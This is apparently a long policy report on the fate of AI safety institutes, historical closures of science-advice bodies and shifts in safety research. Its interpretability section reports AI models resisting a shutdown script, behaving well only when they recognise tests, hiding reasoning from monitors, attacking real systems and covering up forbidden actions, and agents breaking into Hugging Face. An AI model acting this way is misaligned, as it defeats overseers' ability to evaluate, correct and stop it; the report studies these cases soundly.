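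Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Cairncross, who helped stop the institute's publications, would now supervise its senior officials. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope is to staff such institutions with nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

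The UK's experience suggests that an institute can be close to the head of government without being silenced. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025 while staying at the institute, which continued to publish. The US case differs partly because Kratsios and Cairncross are political appointees who would be managing the US institute's researchers, whereas Leung took UK AISI's expertise into the prime minister's office. Since Lutnick invited them in, the US institute has lost two directors and most of its public output and has gained no funding. Congress had already set the 2026 budget by then, so the part of the supporters' argument about funding can't be properly tested until the next budget.

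### What ten million dollars buys

The US institute received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024 to 2026. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power, travel or outside contractors, so the actual staff must be smaller. A budget the size of the UK institute's would pay for several teams of specialists and grants to outsiders.

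Pay is another difficulty. Kratsios told the hearing that the people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

The institute's tiny budget offers some protection, since closing the institute would save the government almost nothing. But it also leaves the institute dependent on a few people, and losing three senior officials to the White House hurts a group of 30 far more than it would a group of 200.

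### A bill to put the institute into law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026, with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. A week later, on June 25, the House Science Committee voted for it unanimously, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

The text prepared for that vote, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days, although its table of contents entry still has the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would test models under voluntary agreements with developers and could not issue regulations. It could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal pay scales, at salaries up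 to the vice president's.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but an authorisation only permits spending, so the institute would still depend on its annual appropriation. The whole section would expire five years after becoming law, so a researcher hired at the start would have a legally established employer for about as long as a typical university grant lasts, or a little longer.

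The bill would have prevented some of the events of 2026 but not others.

| Event or risk | Position if the bill became law |
|---|---|
| The administration closes the institute | It would need Congress to change the law, until the five years run out |
| The commerce secretary replaces a director within days | Still possible, because the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on removal |
| Officials halt published evaluations | The director would decide what to publish, but is not obliged to publish anything |
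| The White House takes over management | The institute would belong to NIST by law, though informal reporting could continue |
| The budget stays at $10 million | Still possible, because Congress can appropriate less than it authorises |

The bill's section on publication is weak, even though the committee took up the bill two weeks after the halt. The director "may" release an evaluation but is not required to, and the institute would need a company's consent to publish any information the company had supplied. The consent requirement protects trade secrets and probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but it would also let them keep embarrassing details out of a report. The bill is stronger on influence. It would give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send advice directly to the National Security Council. The institute would get some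 of the prominence that supporters of the White House arrangement want, without its staff having to answer to political advisers.

Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. He proposed $100 million a year at the committee meeting, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the limit of 15 experts. In July, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, he told Kratsios that the institute would probably need close to $100 million. A broader House bill has a similar figure, $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But it would also override many state AI laws, which has drawn opposition from Democrats, labour groups and AI safety advocates. That dispute could delay the institute's funding, even though hardly anyone objects to the funding itself.

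### What the new Congress may change

After the committee's vote, the bill would still need to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature. If that does not happen by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, the bill would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and will control the new Congress, which probably improves the prospects for funding. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, has said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, and the outgoing Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million. Because both parties' leaders on the committee are in favour, the change of majority may affect the bill's chances less than the crowded calendar and the dispute over state laws.

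It will matter more for oversight. Budd and Khanna could only request answers in their letters. A committee majority can call hearings and issue subpoenas, so Democrats could demand the instructions that stopped publication and ask officials under oath why Burns and Fall left. They could also use the annual spending law, which the president has to sign to keep the government open, to raise the institute's appropriation or require it to publish. A publishing requirement would normally last only a year.

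None of this would let Congress run the institute. Trump can veto a separate bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. The administration would still choose the director, and a director who did not want to publish could comply with most reporting requirements by releasing very little.

### Canada and South Korea

Canada announced its own institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. This is about US$7 million a year, not far below the American figure, though Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size. Like the British and American institutes, it was created by a government decision and has no statute of its own. Much of its research money goes through the National Research Council and CIFAR, an established research organisation. Researchers paid this way work for a university or another existing body, so they would still have an employer if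 the government stopped supporting the institute, though perhaps no funding for their project.

South Korea opened an institute in the same month, inside a large government-funded research centre for electronics and telecommunications. Unlike the other three, it has since gained a basis in law. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, permits the science minister to run an AI safety institute but does not require it, so a future minister could close the institute without asking the legislature. Obernolte's bill would bind the American government more firmly, but only for five years.

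## What do abolished science-advice bodies suggest about the future of AI institutes?

A public body can still exist in law after it has lost its funding and staff. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by law to advise it on science and technology. That law is still in force, but OTA closed in September 1995 because Congress had stopped funding it. Britain, Canada and Australia have also closed bodies that gave them technical advice, while a few similar bodies have survived serious attacks. The oldest AI institutes date only from 2023, so these cases are probably the best guide to how one might end.

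### What OTA did

Congress created OTA to reduce its dependence on the executive branch for technical advice. Members often had to judge a new programme on the testimony of the officials who wanted to run it, and OTA gave them a second opinion. Its main reports, called assessments, described the likely effects of a technology and set out the options, but after the first assessment OTA stopped recommending a particular one. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, decided which studies went ahead and reviewed the reports before release.

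The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), like the Congressional Research Service, was an advisory body to Congress. The Service's history of it, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts about 750 OTA publications, on subjects from energy to health care. OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. About 190 people worked there at the end. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, so the rest were probably temporary staff and contractors. According to one Republican congressman, a single OTA study of a plan to buy computers helped save the government $368 million, almost 17 times OTA's 1995 budget.

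### Why Congress stopped paying

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to shrink the government. The next month, Senate Republicans voted to recommend closing OTA. Connie Mack, a Florida senator who had helped write the recommendation, became chairman of the subcommittee that set OTA's budget. By March he had said he would end its funding, according to the American Institute of Physics's *On the Edge* (1995).

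Abolishing OTA saved very little. The agency cost $22 million, or about 0.9% of the $2.4 billion legislative budget, according to AIP (1995). Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, argues in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that OTA's small size made it a convenient target, because Republicans could claim to have cut an entire agency while giving up very little. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, lost 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998 but stayed open.

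Republicans gave two practical reasons for closing OTA. One was that its reports came out after Congress had made its decisions, a complaint made by Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee. The complaint was often fair, since a full assessment usually took 18 months to two years. OTA's director acknowledged this but said that his staff could brief committees on unfinished studies (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*).

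The second reason was duplication. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee, said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. This was less convincing, because the Senate Appropriations Committee, which approved OTA's closure, warned that OTA and the research service worked so differently that merging them would substantially harm the research service.

Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased. In the 1980s OTA questioned in its reports whether President Reagan's planned missile shield would work, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the reports "pernicious and distorted". Blair says they dealt with a technical question and were not the main reason for the closure. The timing makes this hard to judge, because Republicans did not control the House between OTA's founding and 1995, and could have resented the reports for years without being able to act.

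Blair puts more weight on OTA's lack of supporters in Congress. Committee leaders and the board requested its studies, so ordinary members had little to do with it. By his account, about a third of Congress was new in 1995, and the new members did not know what OTA was. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," John Gibbons, who had directed OTA for 14 years, told Leary.

Still, OTA came close to surviving. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, and Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed paying for a smaller version out of the Library of Congress's budget. The Librarian of Congress lobbied against them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) describes how the House voted on the amendment three times within twelve hours. It passed easily the first time. The presiding officer gaveled the second vote closed with the amendment one vote short, while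 two supporters were running down the aisle. After an uproar, the leadership allowed a third vote, and the amendment passed again.

Even then, Republican leaders were promising to remove OTA from the final bill, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). On July 20 the Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment that would have saved OTA. *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from the social science association COSSA, reports that a committee of both houses then dropped the $15 million the House had voted for. If five senators had changed sides, OTA might well have survived with fewer staff. It was vulnerable because it was slow and lacked allies, but its closure was not inevitable.

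### What happened to the staff

OTA's staff had about ten months' warning, during which they sometimes expected OTA to survive with 20% to 50% fewer resources and sometimes expected it to close. They received 60 days' severance pay. They had no active civil-service status, so they could not use a rule that helped other congressional employees move into permanent government jobs. George Brown, a Democrat on OTA's board, told the House, "We have treated these people poorly."

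Some of OTA's 130 professional staff left early, but most stayed to finish their work and delivered a record 61 reports that year, some of them shortened. Leary reported that several large studies were too far from completion to finish in time, including one on weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists or small nations. A small team stayed into 1996 to put all of OTA's reports on CD-ROM and give copies to universities.

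Former staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) set up an alumni network called xOTA, according to an archived page from the office. There is little public information about what most of them did next. One former analyst, John Alic, gave up a tenured university post in the late 1970s to join OTA. He was still writing about technology policy in 2023, according to a profile by NNCTA, a network of technology analysts. He may not be typical, since people who stay in a field are easier to trace than people who leave it.

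### Why OTA never came back

Because the 1972 law is still in force, Congress could in principle reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new board. Supporters have been trying since 2001, when Representative Rush Holt proposed $20 million a year and found 87 co-sponsors. The bill never left committee. Later supporters asked for much less. Between 2011 and 2018 the House rejected five amendments to restart OTA, including one in 2016 that lost 179 to 223. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final spending law did not include it. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again, and Representative Mark Takano's office was planning another bill late that year, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

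Suspicion of bias is one reason for these failures. Another is that supporters usually had to take the money from another part of Congress's budget, such as building maintenance, as Houghton had tried to take it from the Library.

Congress also found a partial substitute for OTA in GAO. In 2002 it gave GAO up to $500,000 for a trial technology assessment, and GAO had published 16 assessments by April 2020. GAO set up a larger science team in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140. When Congress commissioned a study of its scientific advice, the reviewers did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO instead. Blair thinks GAO's work still lacks some of OTA's strengths, such as peer review and access to expert staff. But once a substitute exists, supporters of the original have to show that the substitute is inadequate,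 as well as that the original was useful.

If the law that created a body stays in force after its funding ends, it can sometimes help the body return. Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures, in 1995. The Conference reopened in 2009 with $1.5 million, but fourteen years was far too long for the people who lost their jobs to wait.

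### Closures in Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution began in 1970 under a royal warrant, an executive act rather than a statute. In 1983 it recommended phasing out lead in petrol, and the government agreed almost at once. The Sustainable Development Commission, set up in 2000, advised ministers and later audited how well departments met their environmental promises. The coalition government that took office in May 2010 announced in July that it would close both bodies, and they had closed by the end of March 2011. Ministers said they would build sustainability into every department's work, and AI companies say much the same about safety when they break up a safety team.

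Canada's National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy started in 1988 and gained its own statute in 1993. It brought business leaders, environmentalists and others together to advise the government, and several of its reports favoured putting a price on carbon. The Conservatives, who opposed a carbon tax, won a parliamentary majority in 2011. The next year they moved to abolish the round table through a large budget bill. John Baird, the foreign minister, asked why taxpayers should pay for more than ten reports promoting a tax that Canadians had rejected. The round table closed in March 2013.

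In Australia, Tony Abbott's government tried to close two climate bodies, only one of which had been set up by statute. The other was the Climate Commission, which Labor had created in 2011 to explain climate science to the public. Abbott's government abolished it in September 2013, a day after taking office. Within a week its members had relaunched it as the Climate Council, and the public donated about A$1 million. Several of them worked unpaid at first. The Climate Change Authority, which advised on emissions targets, had a statute, so Abbott needed the Senate's agreement to abolish it. He could not get that agreement, and the authority survived, though with far fewer staff.

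The Canadian and Australian cases suggest that a statute best protects a body when the people who want to close it do not control the legislature. Canada's government had the votes to repeal its statute, but Australia's did not.

### The dismissal of the National Science Board

A statute that requires a body to exist also does not protect its members from dismissal. On April 24, 2026, President Trump dismissed the entire National Science Board, which the law has required since 1950. The board helps set the policy of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and advises Congress and the president. Its 24 members, scientists who serve part-time for six years, learned of their dismissal by email, according to AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026).

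The dismissals left the NSF with no board, director or deputy director, as Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026) reported. Trump did not need to change the law to dismiss the board, although it was the part of the NSF's leadership meant to outlast a single president. Most members presumably had other jobs, so few lost their livelihood, but the NSF had already lost about a third of its own staff since the start of 2025.

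### Bodies that survived

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) by statute in 1974, and its estimates of what bills would cost have annoyed both parties ever since. In 2017, after the CBO published unwelcome estimates for the Republican health-care plan, some House Republicans tried to abolish the division that produces them. The House rejected the attempt by a large margin. Congress's procedures call for a CBO estimate of nearly every bill that a committee approves, so members would have needed a replacement immediately.

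Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is partly modelled on OTA. It started in 1989 with funding from donations. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. Its best-known products are four-page briefings that any member can use, so POST has avoided two of OTA's weaknesses, slowness and distance from ordinary members. But it has also faced less hostility than OTA did, so its design may not be why it has survived.

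The US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research narrowly avoided abolition. In December 1994 it published a guideline on back pain that found little evidence for some common operations. Back surgeons lobbied against it, and in 1995 House Republicans tried to end the agency's funding. The agency survived with a budget cut of about a fifth. It then stopped writing guidelines, so the staff who wrote them lost that work even though their employer survived. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy". In 2025 the health department dismissed many of the agency's staff and announced that it would merge the agency into another office.

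| Body | Legal basis | Source of money | Whom it served | Whom it angered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Statute | Congress, yearly | Committee leaders | Republicans, over missile defence | Lost funding in 1995 |
| Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution | Royal warrant | UK government | Ministers and Parliament | Nobody in particular | Closed in 2011 |
| Sustainable Development Commission | No statute | UK and devolved governments | Ministers | Departments it criticised | Closed in 2011 |
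| National Round Table | Statute | Canadian government | Ministers | Opponents of a carbon tax | Closed in 2013 |
| Climate Commission | No statute | Australian government, later donors | The public | Opponents of a carbon price | Closed in 2013, then relaunched |
| National Science Board | Statute | Congress, yearly | The NSF, Congress and the president | The White House | All members dismissed in 2026 |
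| Climate Change Authority | Statute | Australian government | Ministers and parliament | Opponents of a carbon price | Survived, much smaller |
| CBO | Statute | Congress, yearly | All of Congress | Sponsors of costly bills | Survived |
| POST | Decision of Parliament | Donors, later Parliament | All members | Few people | Survived |
| Health research agency | Statute | Congress, yearly | Doctors and patients | Back surgeons | Survived in 1995, with less to do |

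### How much ten cases can show

Three of the six bodies with a statute survived, compared with one of the four without. This is very weak evidence that a statute helps. If the four survivors had been picked from the ten at random, at least three of them would have had a statute 45% of the time.

Being useful to ordinary legislators looks like better protection. CBO and POST were both useful in this way and both survived, while only two of the other eight bodies did. If the four survivors had been picked at random from the ten, both would have been among them only 13% of the time. But patterns like this are easy to find once the results are known, and with so few cases the survivors will nearly always share something.

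The ten cases also come from only about seven political decisions, since the two British commissions closed together, the two Australian bodies faced the same government, and the same Congress attacked OTA and the health agency. All ten are famous because they were closed, attacked or admired. Hundreds of other advisory committees have carried on without anyone writing about them, so the table can't show how often such bodies close.

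The timing of the closures is more consistent. In all five cases, politicians decided to close the body within a year after an election gave a party control of the government or the legislature. Ministers who have just taken office owe nothing to their predecessors' advisers and want to show that they are saving money. But such elections did not usually lead to a closure. The royal commission survived four changes of governing party before the government closed it after the fifth.

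### Applying this to AI institutes

UK AISI and the US institute have each survived one change of government, Britain's in 2024 and America's in 2025. The next general election in Britain is due by August 2029, and the next US presidential election is in November 2028. The older cases suggest that the riskiest period for each institute will be the first year after a change of party. But the halt to the US institute's publications and the dismissal of the National Science Board both came well into a presidential term, so staff can't assume that later years are safe.

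UK AISI has no statutory basis, so a British minister could close it by announcement, as ministers did with the two environmental commissions. An act of Parliament would probably delay closure only slightly, because a British government usually has the votes to repeal a law. A statute would give more protection in the United States, where different parties often control Congress and the White House. Even there, Congress could leave the law in place and withhold the money, as it did with OTA.

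The US institute's tiny budget may protect it less than it seems to, because OTA's opponents cared more about closing an agency than about the amount they saved. An official who wanted to close the institute could also argue, as Packard did of OTA, that someone else already does the work, now that the National Security Agency has a leading role in measuring models' cyber abilities.

Unlike OTA, the institute has a large parent agency, NIST, which could move some of the staff to other work if the institute closed. In 2007 Congress abolished the Technology Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that oversaw NIST, but NIST continued to operate.

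AI institutes differ from advisory bodies in other ways. The law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, and OTA mostly gathered and weighed what outside experts knew. AI institutes test products themselves. A test takes far less time than an OTA assessment, so the complaint about slowness applies less to them. Their tests are also harder to replace, because few organisations have the necessary staff, computing power and access to unreleased models. Officials deciding whether to restrict a new model may need the results within days, which puts an institute in a position a little like CBO's. But no rule makes those officials wait for an evaluation, whereas Congress's procedures make it wait for a cost estimate.

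The institutes' work with classified information gives them allies in the security agencies, whom politicians find hard to ignore. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, an internal think tank that studies long-term military competition, may be an example. The defence secretary abolished it in 2025 and later restored it with a smaller budget. But secrecy makes it hard to win support from the public and Congress. It may also prevent people who leave an AI institute from showing their best work to future employers, whereas OTA's staff could show their reports.

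The institutes also depend on the companies whose models they test. Back surgeons had to persuade Congress to punish the health research agency, but an AI company that disliked an evaluation could stop sharing its unreleased models, since the testing agreements are voluntary. So an institute could lose much of its purpose without any minister deciding to close it. OpenAI currently supports a larger budget for the US institute, but it might withdraw that support if a test result delayed an important product.

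For the same reasons, the staff of a closed AI institute would find it hard to repeat the Climate Council's recovery. The Council's members could resume explaining published climate science once donors funded them. Donors could also pay the AI staff's salaries, but they could not give them security clearances, and the new organisation would have to ask each company again for access to its models.

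## What happens when a safety job survives but its purpose changes?

The halt to the US institute's publications in June 2026 was a clear change of purpose, but less obvious cases need a more exact definition. A job's purpose changes when someone keeps the same post and employer, but the goal of their work, the subjects they may study or the findings they may publish change in a way meant to last.

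Whether a job's purpose has changed depends on how broadly that purpose is described. Nearly all work at a safety organisation fits "make AI go well", so a purpose described that way would hardly ever change. It would change every few months if it were described as narrowly as "improve this algorithm". The most useful description is probably the one the employer gave when hiring the person, because that is what they turned down other jobs for.

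Ordinary reprioritising leaves that goal alone. A tester who moves from chemical weapons to cyberattacks, because new models have become much better at hacking, is still measuring dangerous capabilities. Promotion into management gives a person a different post, and someone else can take over the old one. (If nobody does, the work has ended, and the promotion may be a polite way of ending it.)

In an open policy dispute, the employee objects to what the employer is doing rather than to a change in their own work. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble". Someone could hold that view while still doing the job they were hired for.

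### What to look for

Employers rarely announce a change of purpose, but staff and job applicants can look for signs of one. The simplest sign is a change in what managers praise and promote people for. A team may keep its name, but its purpose has changed if it used to get credit for finding faults in models and now gets credit for helping a product ship on time.

Who can block publication also matters. Almost every employer reviews papers before release, often for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping dangerous details private. It is more worrying if the person with the final decision is responsible for the employer's reputation, or if unfavourable results are held up more often than favourable ones. Staff can check whether results are held up unevenly by listing the papers they finished last year and noting which were published.

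A ban on a subject is easy to spot when it is in writing. In its 2025 AI plan, for example, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks, as Brookings describes. Unwritten bans are harder to detect because researchers soon stop proposing projects they expect managers to reject.

Who receives the findings also matters. A published risk assessment can embarrass the employer into acting, but one that goes only to the executive who wants to release the model works only if that executive is willing to listen.

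### The wording change at NIST

In November 2023 NIST invited organisations to join a consortium to support the US institute's work. The invitation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), listed desired expertise, including "AI Safety", "Responsible AI" and "AI Fairness". The revised agreement of March 2025 left out all three. According to WIRED, it also dropped work on tools for authenticating digital content, one of the consortium's original tasks. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by April the directive against "ideological bias" was reaching government scientists as well as outside partners.

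NIST did not employ the members, which were companies, universities and other organisations, so the new wording could not directly end anyone's job. But a university group that had joined to work on fairness would have had to do that work elsewhere or describe it as something else.

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that the US institute's new name would keep the word "safety", but the name announced in June did not. A year later NIST removed the word from the consortium's name too. The consortium would now focus on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, which gave them a clearer opportunity to refuse than most employees get when the purpose of their job changes.

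Some of the earlier subjects survived. One of the consortium's six task groups is looking for ways to reduce misinformation and faulty reasoning in language models, so that intelligence analysts can use them with confidence. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security. The change may have done little more than relabel the work of researchers in these areas, but it probably affected fairness specialists considerably more. FedScoop noted that it had been unclear what the consortium was doing, so it is hard to say how much work was at stake.

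NIST justified the new focus by citing an executive order and the administration's AI plan, not any new finding about AI risk. An elected government is entitled to set such priorities, but the change isn't evidence that the earlier work was useless.

### OpenAI's economists

The economics researcher Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 and went to METR. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. At least one other member of his team had also left in recent months. According to Gizmodo's summary of the same investigation, OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace.

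The economists whom OpenAI moved from its AGI Readiness team in 2024 kept their jobs, but if Cunningham is right, the purpose of their work, or of their new colleagues' work, changed within a year.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the company's side in an internal memo that WIRED quoted. He argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution, and that because it puts AI into the world, it should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. That is a good reason to build solutions, but it doesn't explain why the company would publish less research.

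OpenAI also says that it supports independent inquiry and brings in academic economists part-time to lead their own work. These economists can object more easily than full-time employees because they have a university to return to if they disagree with the company.

The public evidence comes from a single investigation that relied partly on unnamed sources. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know which papers the company held back and why.

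### Two interpretability teams change direction

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic used to aim for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Both have moved towards work with quicker practical uses and have publicly explained why.

Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, announced its shift in December 2025 in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a model that researchers train to break down another model's internal activity into separate features, in the hope that people can recognise each one. The team's scores on the usual technical measures improved, but it couldn't tell whether better scores meant it understood the model it was studying any better.

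Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Results were similarly poor for "unlearning" (making a model forget something). The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not dismiss them, because they were still good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal.

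In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda also pointed to a success at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found the direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. Their technique was fairly simple, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

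Nanda's team now starts with a problem that matters for safety and picks a task on today's models that would show progress on it. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to know within about two weeks whether an approach is working. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once the instructions made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always allowed it.

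The team denied that it was trying to prove itself useful to Google and said it had a lot of autonomy. It answered the question of whether it was just giving up with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". It had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but its ultimate goal was still for AGI to go well.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on the announcement, was sceptical of this way of choosing projects. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and Ngo thought they might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another reader replied that most progress comes from many small improvements. The team partly agreed with Ngo. It wanted some of the field to keep doing open-ended research, though its members disagreed about how much.

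Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus during 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is the need to work out why models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

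Anthropic had a promising new tool for this by May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A better reconstruction requires a description that contains more information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training does not directly reward accurate explanations, and Lindsey says tools of this kind are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

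The best argument against both teams' decisions comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Each neuron can respond in a positive or negative direction, called a "pole". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model developed in China, about 90% of the poles examined had one main function, and only 2% to 4% were still unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, on an older model, had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

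If Cammarata is right, both teams may have given up on full understanding just as it was becoming easier. But Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what most neurons do is also far from enough to know whether a model will lie. Anthropic would still need to investigate misbehaving models now, even if a full explanation were only a few years away.

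### Which changes followed the evidence?

| Case | What changed | Who decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's consortium | Safety and fairness left the list of wanted skills, and adoption became a goal | The administration | A new government's priorities |
| The US institute in 2026 | Researchers could no longer publish evaluations | White House officials | Fear that people would misuse advanced models |
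| OpenAI's economists | Unfavourable findings became harder to publish, according to WIRED's sources | Management | The company should also build solutions |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Practical tasks replaced complete reverse-engineering | The team | Sparse autoencoders did badly in tests |
| Anthropic's interpretability team | Work useful within 18 months came first | The team, by its own account | Models became harder to monitor and misbehaved in real settings |

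The two interpretability shifts look like reasonable responses to evidence. The Google DeepMind case is the clearest because the team made a prediction, tested it and changed its research direction when the prediction failed. At both companies, people who understood the research explained the decision, and neither team announced new limits on what it could publish.

The purpose of the job still changed for anyone who had joined to reverse-engineer a whole network, as it did for MIRI's theorists when MIRI turned to policy. Even when there is a good reason for the change, the new job may not suit the person who held the old one. But the interpretability researchers could use most of their skills in the new work, while MIRI's theorists mostly could not.

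The Anthropic team's new duties include explaining to the public what causes misalignment in models that Anthropic sells. If the team keeps reporting causes that embarrass the company, staff can take that as a good sign of the team's independence.

### Leaving, protesting and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes the choice these employees face. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave but does not necessarily keep them quiet, so protest has more time to work.

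Exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (criticising it from within) can interfere with each other. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of the critics most likely to improve it. But managers may also ignore a critic they are sure will never leave.

Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the safety researchers who left OpenAI that year went one by one, not in an organised protest. Mira Murati, who often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, left that September, according to Fortune. The researchers who stayed therefore had fewer allies and had lost one of the executives who used to hear their complaints.

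Hirschman also noticed that leaving does not always get a person away from the harm. Unlike someone who stops buying a bad car, someone who quits an AI company still lives in a world with its models. This gives people a reason to stay even as things get worse. The danger is that they can always find such a reason. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance, while the officials felt they had done their duty by objecting.

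### How federal staff respond to new political leaders

American civil servants provide much better data on this question than AI researchers do, because new presidents regularly change the purpose of federal agencies. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied the careers of millions of federal employees between 1988 and 2011. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), they found that senior career staff left at higher rates after presidential elections. The effect was strongest at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the president's.

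Most federal civil servants do not leave when the presidency changes parties. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees changed with each president, but the civil service as a whole showed no such cycle. Many employees therefore spent years working for leaders whose politics they did not share.

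Their work suffered a little. The same study followed officials who manage government contracts and found that their cost overruns were higher under a president of the other party than under one of their own. The difference was about 8% of the average overrun, or $8,000 if the average contract ran $100,000 over budget. Because the study compares the same people over time, the difference can't simply reflect better officials favouring one party. The explanation Spenkuch and colleagues favour is lower morale.

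Political leaders can also weaken officials' incentive to build expertise. Expertise takes years of effort and may be worth little outside the agency, so in the mathematical model in Sean Gailmard and John Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), officials who care about policy invest in it only if they expect to have some say in decisions. Mark Richardson later tested this kind of argument with a survey of federal executives in *Politicization and Expertise*. He linked politicised decision-making to executives being more ready to leave and investing less in expertise. A survey like this can't rule out that people who already planned to leave judged their agency more harshly.

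Staff at an AI institute would probably leave more readily than contract officials, because their skills are scarce and companies pay more for them. Party registration is also only a rough measure of whether someone objects to their new duties. An official can vote against the president without objecting to a new rule about buying computers, whereas a researcher who has lost the right to publish notices the change every week.

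### Broken promises to a cause

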